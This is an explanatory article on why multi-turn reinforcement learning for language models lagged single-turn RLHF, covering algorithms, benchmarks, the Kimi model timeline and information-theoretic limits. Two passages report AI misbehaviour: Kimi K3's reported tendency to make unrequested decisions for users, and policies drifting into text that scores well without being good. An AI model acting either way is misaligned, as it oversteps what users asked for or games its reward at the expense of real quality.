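# Why multi-turn reinforcement learning has been hard to scale to frontier language models

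## Single-turn and multi-turn reinforcement learning for language models

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rewarded actions more likely. When the system is a language model, researchers call it the policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The method became a standard part of building chat assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually rewards one reply at a time. Multi-turn reinforcement learning rewards the outcome of a whole series of replies or actions, such as a repaired program or a settled complaint. Until about 2024, developers had great difficulty applying multi-turn reinforcement learning to their largest models. Since 2025, several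 have done so for coding and tool use, though some of the original obstacles remain.

For example, a language model might be the support agent for an online shop when a customer writes that the shop has charged their card twice. The bank may have placed a temporary hold on the money, which will lapse on its own, or the customer may have ordered twice by mistake and need a refund. In this example, the two causes are equally common. The agent can explain one of them straight away, or first ask whether the customer has one order number or two.

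### One reply, one score

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote model answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. For a prompt x with a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l, training minimised

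−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where r is the reward model's score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The loss shrinks as the preferred reply's score pulls ahead of the other one's.

Reinforcement learning then began, using about 31,000 further prompts without human labels. The program draws a prompt, the policy writes a reply, the reward model scores it with a single number, and an update makes similar replies more or less likely depending on the score. Each prompt is unrelated to the last. The developers also subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the policy favours replies the imitation-trained model would rarely have written, because a policy that drifts too far can produce text that scores well without being good.

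Ouyang and colleagues call this a "bandit environment", which gives a reward and "ends the episode". The name comes from slot machines, where a gambler pulls a lever and collects the payout, and the pull has no effect on the machines available next time. The bandit is contextual when the gambler has some information before choosing, which here is the prompt. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) lists what this setup leaves out of ordinary reinforcement learning. The reply does not determine the next prompt, one reward covers the whole reply, and there is normally no discounting (giving later rewards less weight than earlier ones).

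*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this narrow formulation is appealing mainly because the algorithm does not have to explore how the environment responds to actions. This allows simpler methods, such as direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reinforcement-learning loop.

A bandit prompt can contain a long conversation. Even with five earlier exchanges in the prompt, the problem is still a bandit if the episode ends once the next reply is scored.

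In the support agent example, a labeller compares a clear, courteous explanation of the bank hold with a one-line question about order numbers. The explanation looks complete, while the question hasn't yet helped the customer. If the reward model learns to score the explanation 0.7 and the question 0.4 (these numbers, like the others in the example, are invented), training will teach the agent to explain first.

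The bandit formulation can still favour clarifying questions, because a labeller who thinks ahead might prefer them and the reward model would learn that preference. But the score then depends on the labeller's guess about how the conversation would continue. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) reports that, in a direct comparison on question answering, models learned to ask clarifying questions better from "double-turn" preferences, which take the following exchange into account, than from standard single-turn labels. So at least part of the problem comes from judging a response without considering the exchange that follows.

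### When a reply changes what comes next

The multi-turn problem keeps the conversation going. In the notation of Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, the agent receives a task x. At turn t it has a history h_t, made up of the task, all its own earlier actions and everything that came back. It draws an action from the policy, and the environment returns an observation:

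a_t ~ π(· | h_t)

o_(t+1) ~ P(· | h_t, a_t)

Here P is whatever produces the response, such as a customer, a database or a command line. The exchange runs for at most T turns. The complete record is a trajectory, τ, which receives a single reward, R(τ), at the end. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average R.

The key term is the a_t in P, which means that the agent's choice affects what it reads next. When T = 1, there is no later turn to affect, and the problem reduces to a bandit. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this dependence to classify work in the field, and excludes some that looks multi-turn. For example, it classes MT-Bench, a well-known test of 80 two-turn dialogues, as largely static because the model's first answer does not change the follow-up.

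Formally, this is a Markov decision process, a sequence of choices in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. The customer's latest message is not enough to serve as the state, because "yes, two" means nothing without the question before it. *LMRL Gym* (2023), an early set of multi-turn test tasks, handles this by joining all previous tokens into one state. It also describes the problem as partially observable. In this example, the transcript contains what the customer wrote but may not show what caused the double charge.

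Now let the reward be 1 if the complaint is settled and 0 otherwise. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) lists resolved issues, completed tasks and purchases as outcome signals of this sort for customer conversations. An immediate explanation picks the right cause half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5. Asking first reveals the cause, but suppose one customer in five never writes back. The question then has an expected reward of 0.8, which reverses the ranking of the two replies. If three customers in five never wrote back, the question's expected reward would be only 0.4 and the ranking would reverse again. A whole-conversation reward favors a question only when asking it makes a good outcome more likely.

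Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) draw the same contrast in their paper on *ArCHer*, a method that treats turns and tokens as separate levels of decision. They write that an agent trained on single turns packs as much information as it can into one reply, while a multi-turn agent can gather information first.

An action is a complete message at the turn level and a single token at the token level. Zhou and colleagues count a shopping agent's command "search[queen-sized bed, black]" as one action at the turn level and several at the token level. A message has the same probability at both levels, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. But the length of an episode differs greatly, since five replies of 100 tokens each count as 5 decisions at the turn level and 500 at the token level.

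They also differ in where uncertainty enters. *Agent-R1* (2025) notes that each step within a reply is deterministic, because the new state is the old text plus one more token. New information arrives only between turns. Some of what the policy writes also never reaches the environment. In *SAPO* (2026), each response consists of reasoning and a command, and only the command is sent to the environment.

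### From a score to an update

A reward is a number, and the algorithm has to convert it into a change in billions of parameters. The basic tool is the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t A_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | h_t) ]

J is the average reward, θ stands for the model's parameters, and E means an average over many episodes. ∇ log π_θ(a_t | h_t) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action a_t more likely. The advantage, A_t, measures how much better or worse the action turned out than usual. The update makes the action more likely if A_t is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of A_t.

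The environment's probabilities P do not appear in the formula. Lambert shows that the logarithm of a trajectory's probability splits into a sum of policy terms and a sum of environment terms. The environment terms do not depend on θ, so they vanish from the gradient. The shop can therefore train on conversations with its customers without a mathematical model of them. The same reasoning determines which text the model learns from. *CriticSearch* (2025), which trains a model to use a search engine, applies gradients to the reasoning, queries and answers that the policy wrote and masks out the search results.

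The advantage has an exact definition. Let Q(h, a) be the expected final reward if the agent takes action a after history h and then carries on with its present policy. Let V(h) be the average of Q over the actions that the policy might take there. Then

A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

Subtracting V leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes individual estimates less noisy. Suppose the support agent currently asks its question one time in five. Its average score is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64 under the single-turn scores and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56 under the whole-conversation scores.

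| First reply | Score of the reply alone | Advantage | Share of conversations settled | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain one cause at once | 0.7 | +0.06 | 0.5 | −0.06 |
| Ask about order numbers | 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.8 | +0.24 |

The formula, the model and the replies are the same in both cases, but single-turn training makes the question rarer while multi-turn training makes it more common.

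Generating episodes is expensive, so it is tempting to take several update steps on each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warned that doing this with the plain policy gradient often causes "destructively large policy updates". Their remedy, PPO, tracks how far the policy has moved since it produced the data, through the ratio

ρ_t(θ) = π_θ(a_t | h_t) / π_old(a_t | h_t)

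and maximises

E[ min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t ) ]

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a value the paper suggests, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. In the question example, the old policy asked the question with probability 0.20, and the advantage is positive. Once updates have raised the probability to 0.24, the ratio is 1.2 and the objective goes flat, so this batch stops pushing the probability higher. If some other update has lowered the probability to 0.10, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the full gradient still pushes the probability back up.

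Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result obtained. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82. Removing the clip scored −0.39, which is negative because of a very bad result on one task. The policies were tiny networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so the test is better evidence for clipping in general than for any particular setting in a language model. Language-model versions also usually calculate the ratio for each token, whereas the example above treats the whole question as one action.

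PPO also needs an estimate of V, and it usually gets one from a critic, a second learned model that predicts future reward. In language-model training the critic is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a way to do without it, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. The policy produces a group of G answers to the same question, and the group itself supplies the standard of comparison:

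A_i = ( R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G) ) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The paper used groups of 64 answers to mathematics questions and gave every token in an answer the same advantage. Clipping stays as in PPO.

The multi-turn version is easy to write down. Each member of the group becomes a complete episode, as *SmartSnap* (2025) does for agents. If the support agent handles the double-charge complaint eight times and settles it five times, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each settled conversation receives an advantage of about +0.77 and each failure about −1.29. Every token in a settled conversation gets the same +0.77, whether it belongs to a well-chosen question or to a hasty explanation that happened to be right.

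Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts have the same outcome. If only one attempt in eight had succeeded, that success would have received about +2.65. Lambert also describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. This may not be an improvement, since a rare success on a hard task may be the episode most worth learning from.

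### On-policy and off-policy learning

The policy gradient averages over episodes that the current policy produces. Learning from these episodes is called on-policy, while learning from episodes that an older version of the policy or a different agent produced is called off-policy. For example, a shop with a year of transcripts from its human staff has plenty of off-policy data.

The PPO ratio partly bridges the two. If the old policy asked the question with probability 0.2 and the present one asks it with probability 0.4, each recorded question should count double to reflect how often the present policy would ask it. This reweighting is called importance sampling, and the ratio is the importance ratio. But if the staff never asked about order numbers, there is no recorded conversation to reweight, and the data cannot show what customers would have said.

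In practice, the distinction between on-policy and off-policy training is one of degree. Lambert reports that developers commonly take one to four gradient steps per batch, and after the first step the data come from a slightly outdated policy. Many systems go further and generate episodes on one set of machines while another set trains the model. Most recent results with language models therefore come from training that doesn't fully meet the on-policy assumption of the theory behind it.

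Training on newly sampled data seems to help. In one *DeepSeekMath* experiment, a model with 1.3 billion parameters learned from its own correct answers, sampled either from the initial model or from the current one. The two versions performed about equally early on, but the one using current samples later moved clearly ahead, as one would expect once the model had changed enough that its old answers were no longer representative.

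That experiment used single answers. Over several turns, outdated data causes a further problem because the histories are outdated as well as the replies. A model trained only on conversations begun by another model will, in use, face conversations it began itself, a mismatch that Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Regressing the Relative Future*. But exchanges with people or live websites are slow and expensive, which Zhou and colleagues give as a reason to store and reuse old episodes.

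### Three settings that share a name

Writers use the terms "long horizon" and "delayed reward" to describe at least three kinds of training, and a result from one may not carry over to another.

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, which Lambert puts at 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens for hard problems. If each token counts as a step, that is a very long episode. But *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general survey of the field, still places this kind of reasoning in the bandit setting, where the model receives one prompt, produces its thinking and an answer, and immediately gets a reward. The model receives no new information while it reasons. The support agent could reason about the double charge for 100,000 tokens and still couldn't find out how many order numbers the customer has.

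In tool use over many turns, by contrast, the agent looks up an account, runs a program or edits a file, and reads the output before acting again. According to the survey, the effect of an action is typically unknown in advance and may be random, the reward may come much later, and the environment keeps its state, so some actions cannot be undone. If an agent refunds the wrong order, for example, someone must restore the shop's records before the agent can retry the episode from the same point. However, a program can often check the final result, for instance by running tests on the finished code.

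In conversation, the environment is a person. The same agent response may draw different replies from different customers, or from one customer on different days, and customers may be unsure what they want. Gao and colleagues observe that it is easy to restart the model mid-conversation by feeding it the partial transcript again. Doing the same with a human is hardly practical at scale, so they used a second language model to play the user. The agent then learns to satisfy a simulated user, which may be more patient than a real customer.

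A working support agent would combine all three, reasoning privately, querying the order database and talking to the customer within one episode. The conventions of single-turn training do not specify how to score such an episode. Lambert gives the example of discounting, which serves little purpose when one score covers one reply but may become relevant again when a model makes separate decisions whose consequences unfold over time.

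## How multi-turn training lagged behind RLHF, and when it caught up

In March 2022, OpenAI reported single-turn RLHF on a model with 175 billion parameters. Over the next two years, published multi-turn experiments used much smaller models, from the size of GPT-2 up to about 7 billion parameters. By July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had described training a trillion-parameter model with reinforcement learning in environments where it used tools. The lag was therefore about three years, at least in published work. It is much less clear what the leading companies were doing internally during that time.

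### What OpenAI disclosed

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Labellers preferred the largest version's replies to the original GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 received a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so by this measure training on human feedback improved replies more than making the model over 100 times larger did.

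The team found that a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, so they used one with 6 billion throughout and also initialized the critic from it. Reinforcement learning made the policy worse on several public language tests, but they largely fixed this by mixing next-word prediction into the updates.

OpenAI disclosed very little about how it trained its next model, GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that the model was fine-tuned with RLHF but omits its size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. It also reports that labellers who compared one reply from each model preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 user prompts. This result reflects every difference between the two models, including GPT-4's much better pre-training (the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text) as well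 as any change in RLHF.

Scoring one reply per prompt is consistent with training on single replies, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI trained GPT-4 that way. OpenAI may have tried multi-turn rewards on GPT-4 and given up, used them without saying so, or never tried them. Single-turn training is documented for InstructGPT, but for GPT-4 it is a reasonable inference.

### What small models could do in 2023

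The most useful comparison of multi-turn methods from this period is *LMRL Gym*, by researchers at UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, because they wanted researchers with limited computing budgets to be able to use the tests. The ArCHer experiments of 2024 went up to about 7 billion. The size gap between these experiments and InstructGPT therefore partly reflects who was doing the research, and it is not evidence that anyone had tried larger models and failed.

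Five of the eight tasks are text games: finding a way through a maze, carrying stale food to the fridge in a simulated house (Text-Nav), solving Wordle puzzles, playing full games of chess, and playing chess endgames. The maze and the house each come in two versions, one of which hides the agent's location. The other three tasks are conversations in which a second language model plays the other person. The agent identifies an object in 20 Questions, works out where someone comes from in Guess My City, and sells a car to buyers with different temperaments in Car Dealer.

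Each task comes with recorded episodes, many of them deliberately poor. In the maze episodes, for example, 85% of moves are random, and each episode stays within one of three sections of the maze. No episode shows a good route from the start to the goal, so an agent has to piece one together from parts of different episodes. It must also learn that most of the successful episodes reached the goal because they began close to it.

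The team compared three kinds of imitation with three kinds of reinforcement learning. Plain imitation trains the model to reproduce the recorded moves. Filtered imitation uses only the best episodes (the top 10% for the conversations). In online filtered imitation, the model generates new episodes and imitates the best ones.

Two of the reinforcement-learning methods, Monte Carlo returns and ILQL (Implicit Language Q-Learning), learn from the recordings. The Monte Carlo method trains a model to predict how much reward followed in each recorded episode, and uses the predictions to adjust the imitation model's choices. ILQL instead estimates each step's value from the estimated value of the next step, which in principle lets it combine good parts of different episodes. PPO generates its own episodes, and the team limited it to fewer than 100,000 samples. They also tested GPT-4 with a few examples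 in its prompt and no further training.

In the results below, 0 is the lowest possible return on a task, 50 is the average in the recordings and 100 is the maximum.

| Task | Plain imitation | Filtered imitation | Online filtered imitation | Monte Carlo | ILQL | PPO | GPT-4, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, location shown | 58.2 | 68.9 | 57.4 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 79.7 | 78.2 |
| Maze, location hidden | 53.1 | 50.1 | 53.1 | 52.4 | 76.3 | 42.4 | 60.4 |
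| Text-Nav, location shown | 53.7 | 65.1 | 74.5 | 71.9 | 91.8 | 87.1 | 67.5 |
| Text-Nav, location hidden | 49.7 | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 | 83.7 | 85.5 | 40.2 |
| Wordle | 79.9 | 79.1 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 84.2 | 15.4 |
| Chess | 47.2 | 42.9 | 47.2 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 48.0 | 0 |
| Chess endgames | 35.1 | 17.7 | 36.2 | 50.2 | 45.8 | 77.5 | 0 |
| 20 Questions | 57.1 | 77.1 | 55.2 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 72.9 | 95.7 |
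| Guess My City | 30.0 | 48.0 | 31.6 | 88.0 | 75.0 | 49.9 | 92.3 |
| Car Dealer | 44.5 | 54.8 | 40.4 | 57.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 53.5 |

In every row, the best trained model used reinforcement learning. But ILQL came first four times, PPO three times and Monte Carlo returns three times, so a developer in 2023 could not have relied on any one of them for a new task. Monte Carlo returns, the simpler of the two methods that learn from recordings, did best on all three conversation tasks. The researchers suggest that ILQL's step-by-step value estimates may be harder to scale to complex language.

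PPO matters most for the comparison with RLHF because InstructGPT used it. Filtered imitation beat PPO on 20 Questions, Car Dealer and the maze with hidden locations, and came within two points of it on Guess My City. Online filtered imitation beat PPO by 11 points on Wordle. The paper describes Wordle as the only task where this happened, but imitation also scored higher in the hidden-location maze (53.1 against 42.4). Some of these gaps are small enough to be noise, particularly on Car Dealer. Still, copying good episodes often worked about as well as PPO, which had been so successful for single replies, and it was much easier to run.

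Imitation had a serious weakness too. On chess endgames, training only on won games halved the score, from 35.1 to 17.7. In full games, the share of illegal moves rose from 25% to 35%. The researchers' explanation is that the model had studied winning positions and then found itself in losing ones. (The chess scores near 50 are flattering, because the scale runs down to a return of −401. The full-game agent never won a game.)

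The researchers observed instability in PPO training. They suggest that PPO may have lost to ILQL on Maze and Wordle because of this instability or because it needed more data, but their experiments do not separate the two explanations. PPO also required substantial tuning. In the final settings, the learning rate varied thirtyfold between tasks, the penalty for drifting from the starting model varied a hundredfold, and Wordle needed an extra imitation term in the objective.

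### When the change came

Reinforcement learning on large models grew quickly before most of it became multi-turn. Developers first scaled it up on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. He, Wang and Li (February 2026) wrote that the standard form of this training was still close to a bandit problem, in which the model acts once and receives a reward. They described training over many steps, with sparse and delayed rewards, as a shift then under way. The success of reasoning models therefore does not by itself show that multi-turn training had caught up.

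Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* is one of the earlier public accounts of multi-turn training for agents. It describes an agent, trained end to end, that searches for answers to difficult questions. During training, the agent tries many strategies for a query, receives a reward when its solution is correct, and learns from the whole trajectory. Planning and tool use improve together, without a hand-written workflow. Moonshot AI cites OpenAI's Deep Research, released in February 2025, as earlier work that performed strongly with this approach. Although this description comes from a competitor, it suggests that OpenAI had multi-turn training working in a product by early 2025.

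*Kimi K2*, published in July 2025, gives the clearest date for the change at very large scale. K2 is a Mixture-of-Experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so only 32 billion of its 1 trillion parameters are active for any one token. After pre-training, Moonshot AI generated a large body of tool-use data and then ran a joint reinforcement-learning stage, in which the model interacted with real and synthetic environments. The rewards were based on both results that a program can verify and K2's critiques of its own work. Because the stage was joint, it is unclear from K2's performance how much the multi-turn part contributed.

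*Kimi K2.5* (2026) followed in February, with reinforcement learning on text and images together and a system for splitting a task among several agents working in parallel. *Kimi K3* (2026) came out in July, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Moonshot AI trained it with reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks, and built a system for agent training that preserves the state of each episode and of its sandbox, the isolated computer on which the agent runs its commands. The system supports training at lengths of up to a million tokens, whereas the longest recordings in *LMRL Gym* were chess games averaging 47 moves.

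*Kimi K3*, a set of study notes by Diogenes / Oratis on the developer's report, lists three stages of training. The model first imitates examples. Reinforcement learning then produces nine specialists, divided by domain and level of reasoning effort. Finally, a single model learns from all nine on text that it generates itself. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model with 250 billion parameters (15 billion active), also describes merging specialists. The model's developers built scenarios in conversational tool use, coding and office work for its reinforcement learning. By mid-2026, then, more than one company had used the approach, on models of quite different sizes.

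In its launch announcement, Kimi (2026) says that K3, one of the resulting models, designed a small computer chip in a single autonomous run of 48 hours, using open-source tools and checking the design in simulation. The company also says that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. These results are for the finished model and don't compare it with a version trained on single replies.

Kimi also lists "excessive proactiveness" among K3's limitations. The company says that training heavily on long, challenging tasks has left the model prone to making unexpected decisions for the user when it meets a minor problem or an unclear request. Such a model might well respond to the customer whose card the shop charged twice by choosing an explanation and acting on it. If the company is right about the cause, multi-turn training does not automatically teach a model to ask questions. The training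 episodes would also have to include someone who can answer and a reward that drops when the model guesses wrong.

### Why it took so long

Multi-turn training may have lagged because companies selling chat products did not need it very badly. Ouyang and colleagues found that 45.6% of the prompts behind InstructGPT asked the model to generate text, while only 8.4% were chat. Scoring single replies suited most of what those customers wanted and produced large gains, so companies would have had little reason to pay for training on whole conversations.

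I would be a mistake to lean too heavily on those percentages, however.

They come from a test interface for models that predate ChatGPT, and people tend to use a product for tasks it can already do. By 2023 OpenAI had a very popular conversational product, and *LMRL Gym* notes that even the best models of the time rarely asked clarifying questions. Low demand is therefore a good explanation for the lag in 2022, but a weaker one for 2023 and 2024.

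The difficulty of multi-turn RL also contributed to the lag. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI says it built methods that behave predictably across scales because extensive model-specific tuning is not feasible for very large training runs. OpenAI was describing GPT-4's training in general, but the same concern would apply to any algorithm that needs a different learning rate for Wordle than for 20 Questions. However, single-turn RLHF was also unstable in places, and OpenAI found ways around that. Instability makes a method more expensive to develop, but companies will often pay for that if they expect a large enough benefit.

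Multi-turn training may have lagged because the models were too weak to benefit from it. A policy learns very little from an outcome reward if it almost never succeeds. In OpenAI's 2023 tests, GPT-4 solved 21 of 80 medium and 3 of 45 hard problems from LeetCode, a collection of short programming puzzles. A model at that level would seldom have completed a long repair to a real program, so nearly every episode would have scored zero.

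A more recent experiment supports this. In *oss agentic rl reproduction*, a log of attempts to repeat published training recipes, one training run on simulated retail customer service raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 0.739 to 0.791. The model has about one-fortieth as many parameters as GPT-3 but did well even before this training, so a lack of size was evidently not what held earlier models back on tasks like this. The high starting score matters more here than the gain, which comes from a single run and may be partly due to chance.

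Weak models were able to practise on easier tasks in *LMRL Gym*, with some success. Their weakness therefore better explains why multi-turn training was missing from useful work such as software engineering than why there was so little research on it. *LMRL Gym* attributes the lack of research to the difficulty of evaluation. Multi-turn methods are much harder to evaluate than improvements to single replies because they need something to interact with. There was no established procedure for such evaluations, and studies with human participants were slow and expensive. Convincing simulations of a conversation partner were exceptionally difficult to build until language models became good enough to play the part.

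The shortage of environments is hard to separate from the weakness of the models, because better models also produce better simulated users and synthetic tasks. Together they seem to explain the timing best, since environments and models both improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025, while PPO had been available since 2017. But this judgement relies on the public record. If OpenAI did try multi-turn training on GPT-4 and abandoned it because the runs kept failing, the training method would explain more of the delay.

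The effort that developers later put into environments also suggests that environments had been a constraint. Open Source For You, a trade publication, reports that engineers built AgentENV, a platform for running large numbers of isolated Linux sandboxes, specifically for K3's agent training. Outside the largest companies, such tools remained scarce for some time. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025), which appeared four months after the K2 report, notes that teams lacked software for generating, scheduling and evaluating multi-turn episodes at scale and had to improvise their own.

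Some of this software is now public. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, in *INTELLECT-3*, released the full infrastructure they used for large-scale reinforcement learning on a model with 106 billion parameters. Even so, the attempts in *oss agentic rl reproduction* had very mixed results. One recipe, officially meant for 64 high-end processors, could not run for lack of a sandbox service and training data. Another ran on eight, but its reward kept oscillating and the researcher abandoned it, blaming too many infrastructure bugs. The retail run worked but took about 20 minutes per training step because the simulated customer was slow. A fourth, which taught a 3-billion-parameter model to use a search engine, improved steadily on four processors. The last three used GRPO but differed in model, task and software, so they are only loosely comparable. Still, the researcher attributed both the abandoned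 run and the slow one to problems in the systems around the algorithm.

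## Why a long episode teaches so little

Even when the surrounding systems work, a long episode gives the training algorithm very little to learn from. The support agent might spend 50 turns searching order records, checking with the bank and writing to the customer, after which the algorithm receives only a 1 or a 0. Longer tasks also tend to fail more often, which can make that number even less informative.

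### What a pass or a fail is worth

Information theory measures a result by how much uncertainty it removes. Its unit, the bit, is the information in the outcome of a fair coin toss. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the average number of bits in its reward is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An episode's pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information on average, when the probability of success, p, is 0.5. The average falls towards zero as success becomes very rare or nearly certain. When an agent fails 199 times in 200, one more failure provides almost no information. A success provides more than 7 bits, but the developer has to run about 200 episodes to see one.

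Suppose that a task takes 50 turns, that a single mistake ruins it, and that every turn has the same chance of going right regardless of what came before. Multiplying the 50 chances together gives these results:

| Success per turn | Success over 50 turns | Information in the reward | Groups of eight attempts with no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | 0.97 bits | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 7.7% | 0.39 bits | 53% |
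| 90% | 0.5% | 0.05 bits | 96% |

The last column matters for GRPO because if all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* points out that the same thing happens when every attempt succeeds. At a 90% success rate per turn, a developer who runs 25 groups, or 200 episodes of 50 turns each, can expect one group to contribute to the update.

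The agent that gets 95% of its turns right completes the task 15 times as often as the one that gets 90% right. A modest gain in reliability before reinforcement learning starts can therefore greatly increase how much the model learns from that training.

Real turns are not independent, however, because an agent that runs a faulty command usually sees an error message and can try again. If an agent makes a mistake in 5% of its turns but repairs four-fifths of those mistakes, only 1% of its turns do lasting damage, which puts it in the top row of the table.

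Dependence between steps can also lower the success rate. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, chained school mathematics problems together so that each answer fed into the next problem. Their 3-billion-parameter model solved 82.79% of single problems, so independent errors would give 68.54% on chains of two and 56.75% on chains of three. It solved 35.06% and 20.07%. The researchers attribute the gap to additional skills that long problems need, such as keeping track of intermediate results. Each chain came as a single prompt, with no tool output that might have exposed a mistake. The table therefore underestimates success for agents that get useful feedback and overestimates it for models that lose track of earlier results.

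### Counting bits per token

Pre-training, by contrast, gives the model something to learn from at every token. The philosopher Toby Ord compares pre-training with reinforcement learning in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

A model can learn at most about 16 bits from a token, the information needed to pick one from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Late in pre-training, the model can already predict most of the text, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain to be learned. As a rough check, Ord assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters and learned from about 10¹³ tokens. At about 30 bits per parameter, the model has about 3 bits of storage for each token.

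Ord assumes that episodes of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems are more than 10,000 tokens long. If an episode provides only one bit of information, at the end, that is less than 0.0001 bits per token. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from a mathematics competition, and its May 2025 version used about 23,000.

The estimate for agents is less certain. It starts from tests in which OpenAI's o3 read and wrote around 16 million tokens per task and completed half of the tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that a million of those tokens were output, which gives less than one bit of information per million output tokens. On these figures, a token of pre-training offers at least 30,000 times as much information as a token of reasoning practice and 3 million times as much as a token of agent practice. If Ord overestimated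 the output by a factor of ten, the ratio for agent practice would still be at least 300,000.

Reinforcement learning has a second disadvantage, which appears when we count bits per answer instead of per token. Suppose a question has a one-token answer, which the model gets right with probability p. Supervised learning shows the model the correct answer, which provides −log₂ p bits. Reinforcement learning shows only whether the model's own answer was right, which provides H(p) bits on average. If the model is right once in 100,000 attempts, supervised learning provides 16.6 bits and reinforcement learning provides 0.0002. At p = 0.5 both provide 1 bit, and above that reinforcement learning provides more.

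Each method is ahead over half the range, but most of the work of training a weak model lies at the low end if every tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of computing, as scaling laws for pre-training suggest. Going from one success in 100,000 to one in ten takes four such improvements, all where the reward carries little information. The two handicaps also multiply, because long episodes mean fewer samples for a given amount of computing and rare successes mean fewer bits per sample.

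Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* uses the bit count to make a prediction about LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, a very small set of added weights should be able to hold all of it. The company, which makes tools for training models, ran reinforcement learning on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which comes to at most 320,000 bits. The smallest version of LoRA still had 3 million parameters, and it performed as well as training the whole model. By the same count, the 5.3 million episodes used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

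This result is good evidence that reinforcement learning makes small changes, but it also shows that small changes can improve a model considerably.

### Fewer bits, but more relevant ones

Ord acknowledges several weaknesses in the argument. The figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training. The information also differs in value, because whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of the internet consists of details such as the exact wording of a hasty comment.

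Most of the predictions a model learns to make in pre-training have little to do with completing any particular task. Reinforcement learning supplies very few bits, but they all concern the outcome the developer wants. If a strong base model already has most of the knowledge it needs, a small correction toward that outcome may be enough.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, explain how this could work. When a model makes several attempts at a problem, helpful features tend to appear in the rewarded attempts. Irrelevant features, such as a choice of phrasing, appear in both rewarded and unrewarded attempts and cancel out over many samples. A demonstration has no such contrast, so the model has to learn all of it, including the parts that don't matter.

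They tested the idea by training just 13 parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training with GRPO raised the model's score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while supervised training of the same 13 parameters raised it to 83%. With 120 parameters, GRPO reached 95% and supervised training reached 84%.

Some of the 15-point gain may reflect the test's format, since the same model scores 88.2% without any training in another set-up in the paper. The result on six mathematics tests is more convincing. Training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training the whole model. But the researchers note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pre-training, which would leave them less to learn from reinforcement learning. The model also answered each problem in a single turn, so the experiment shows little about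 whether the signal stays as clean over 50 turns with unpredictable tools and customers.

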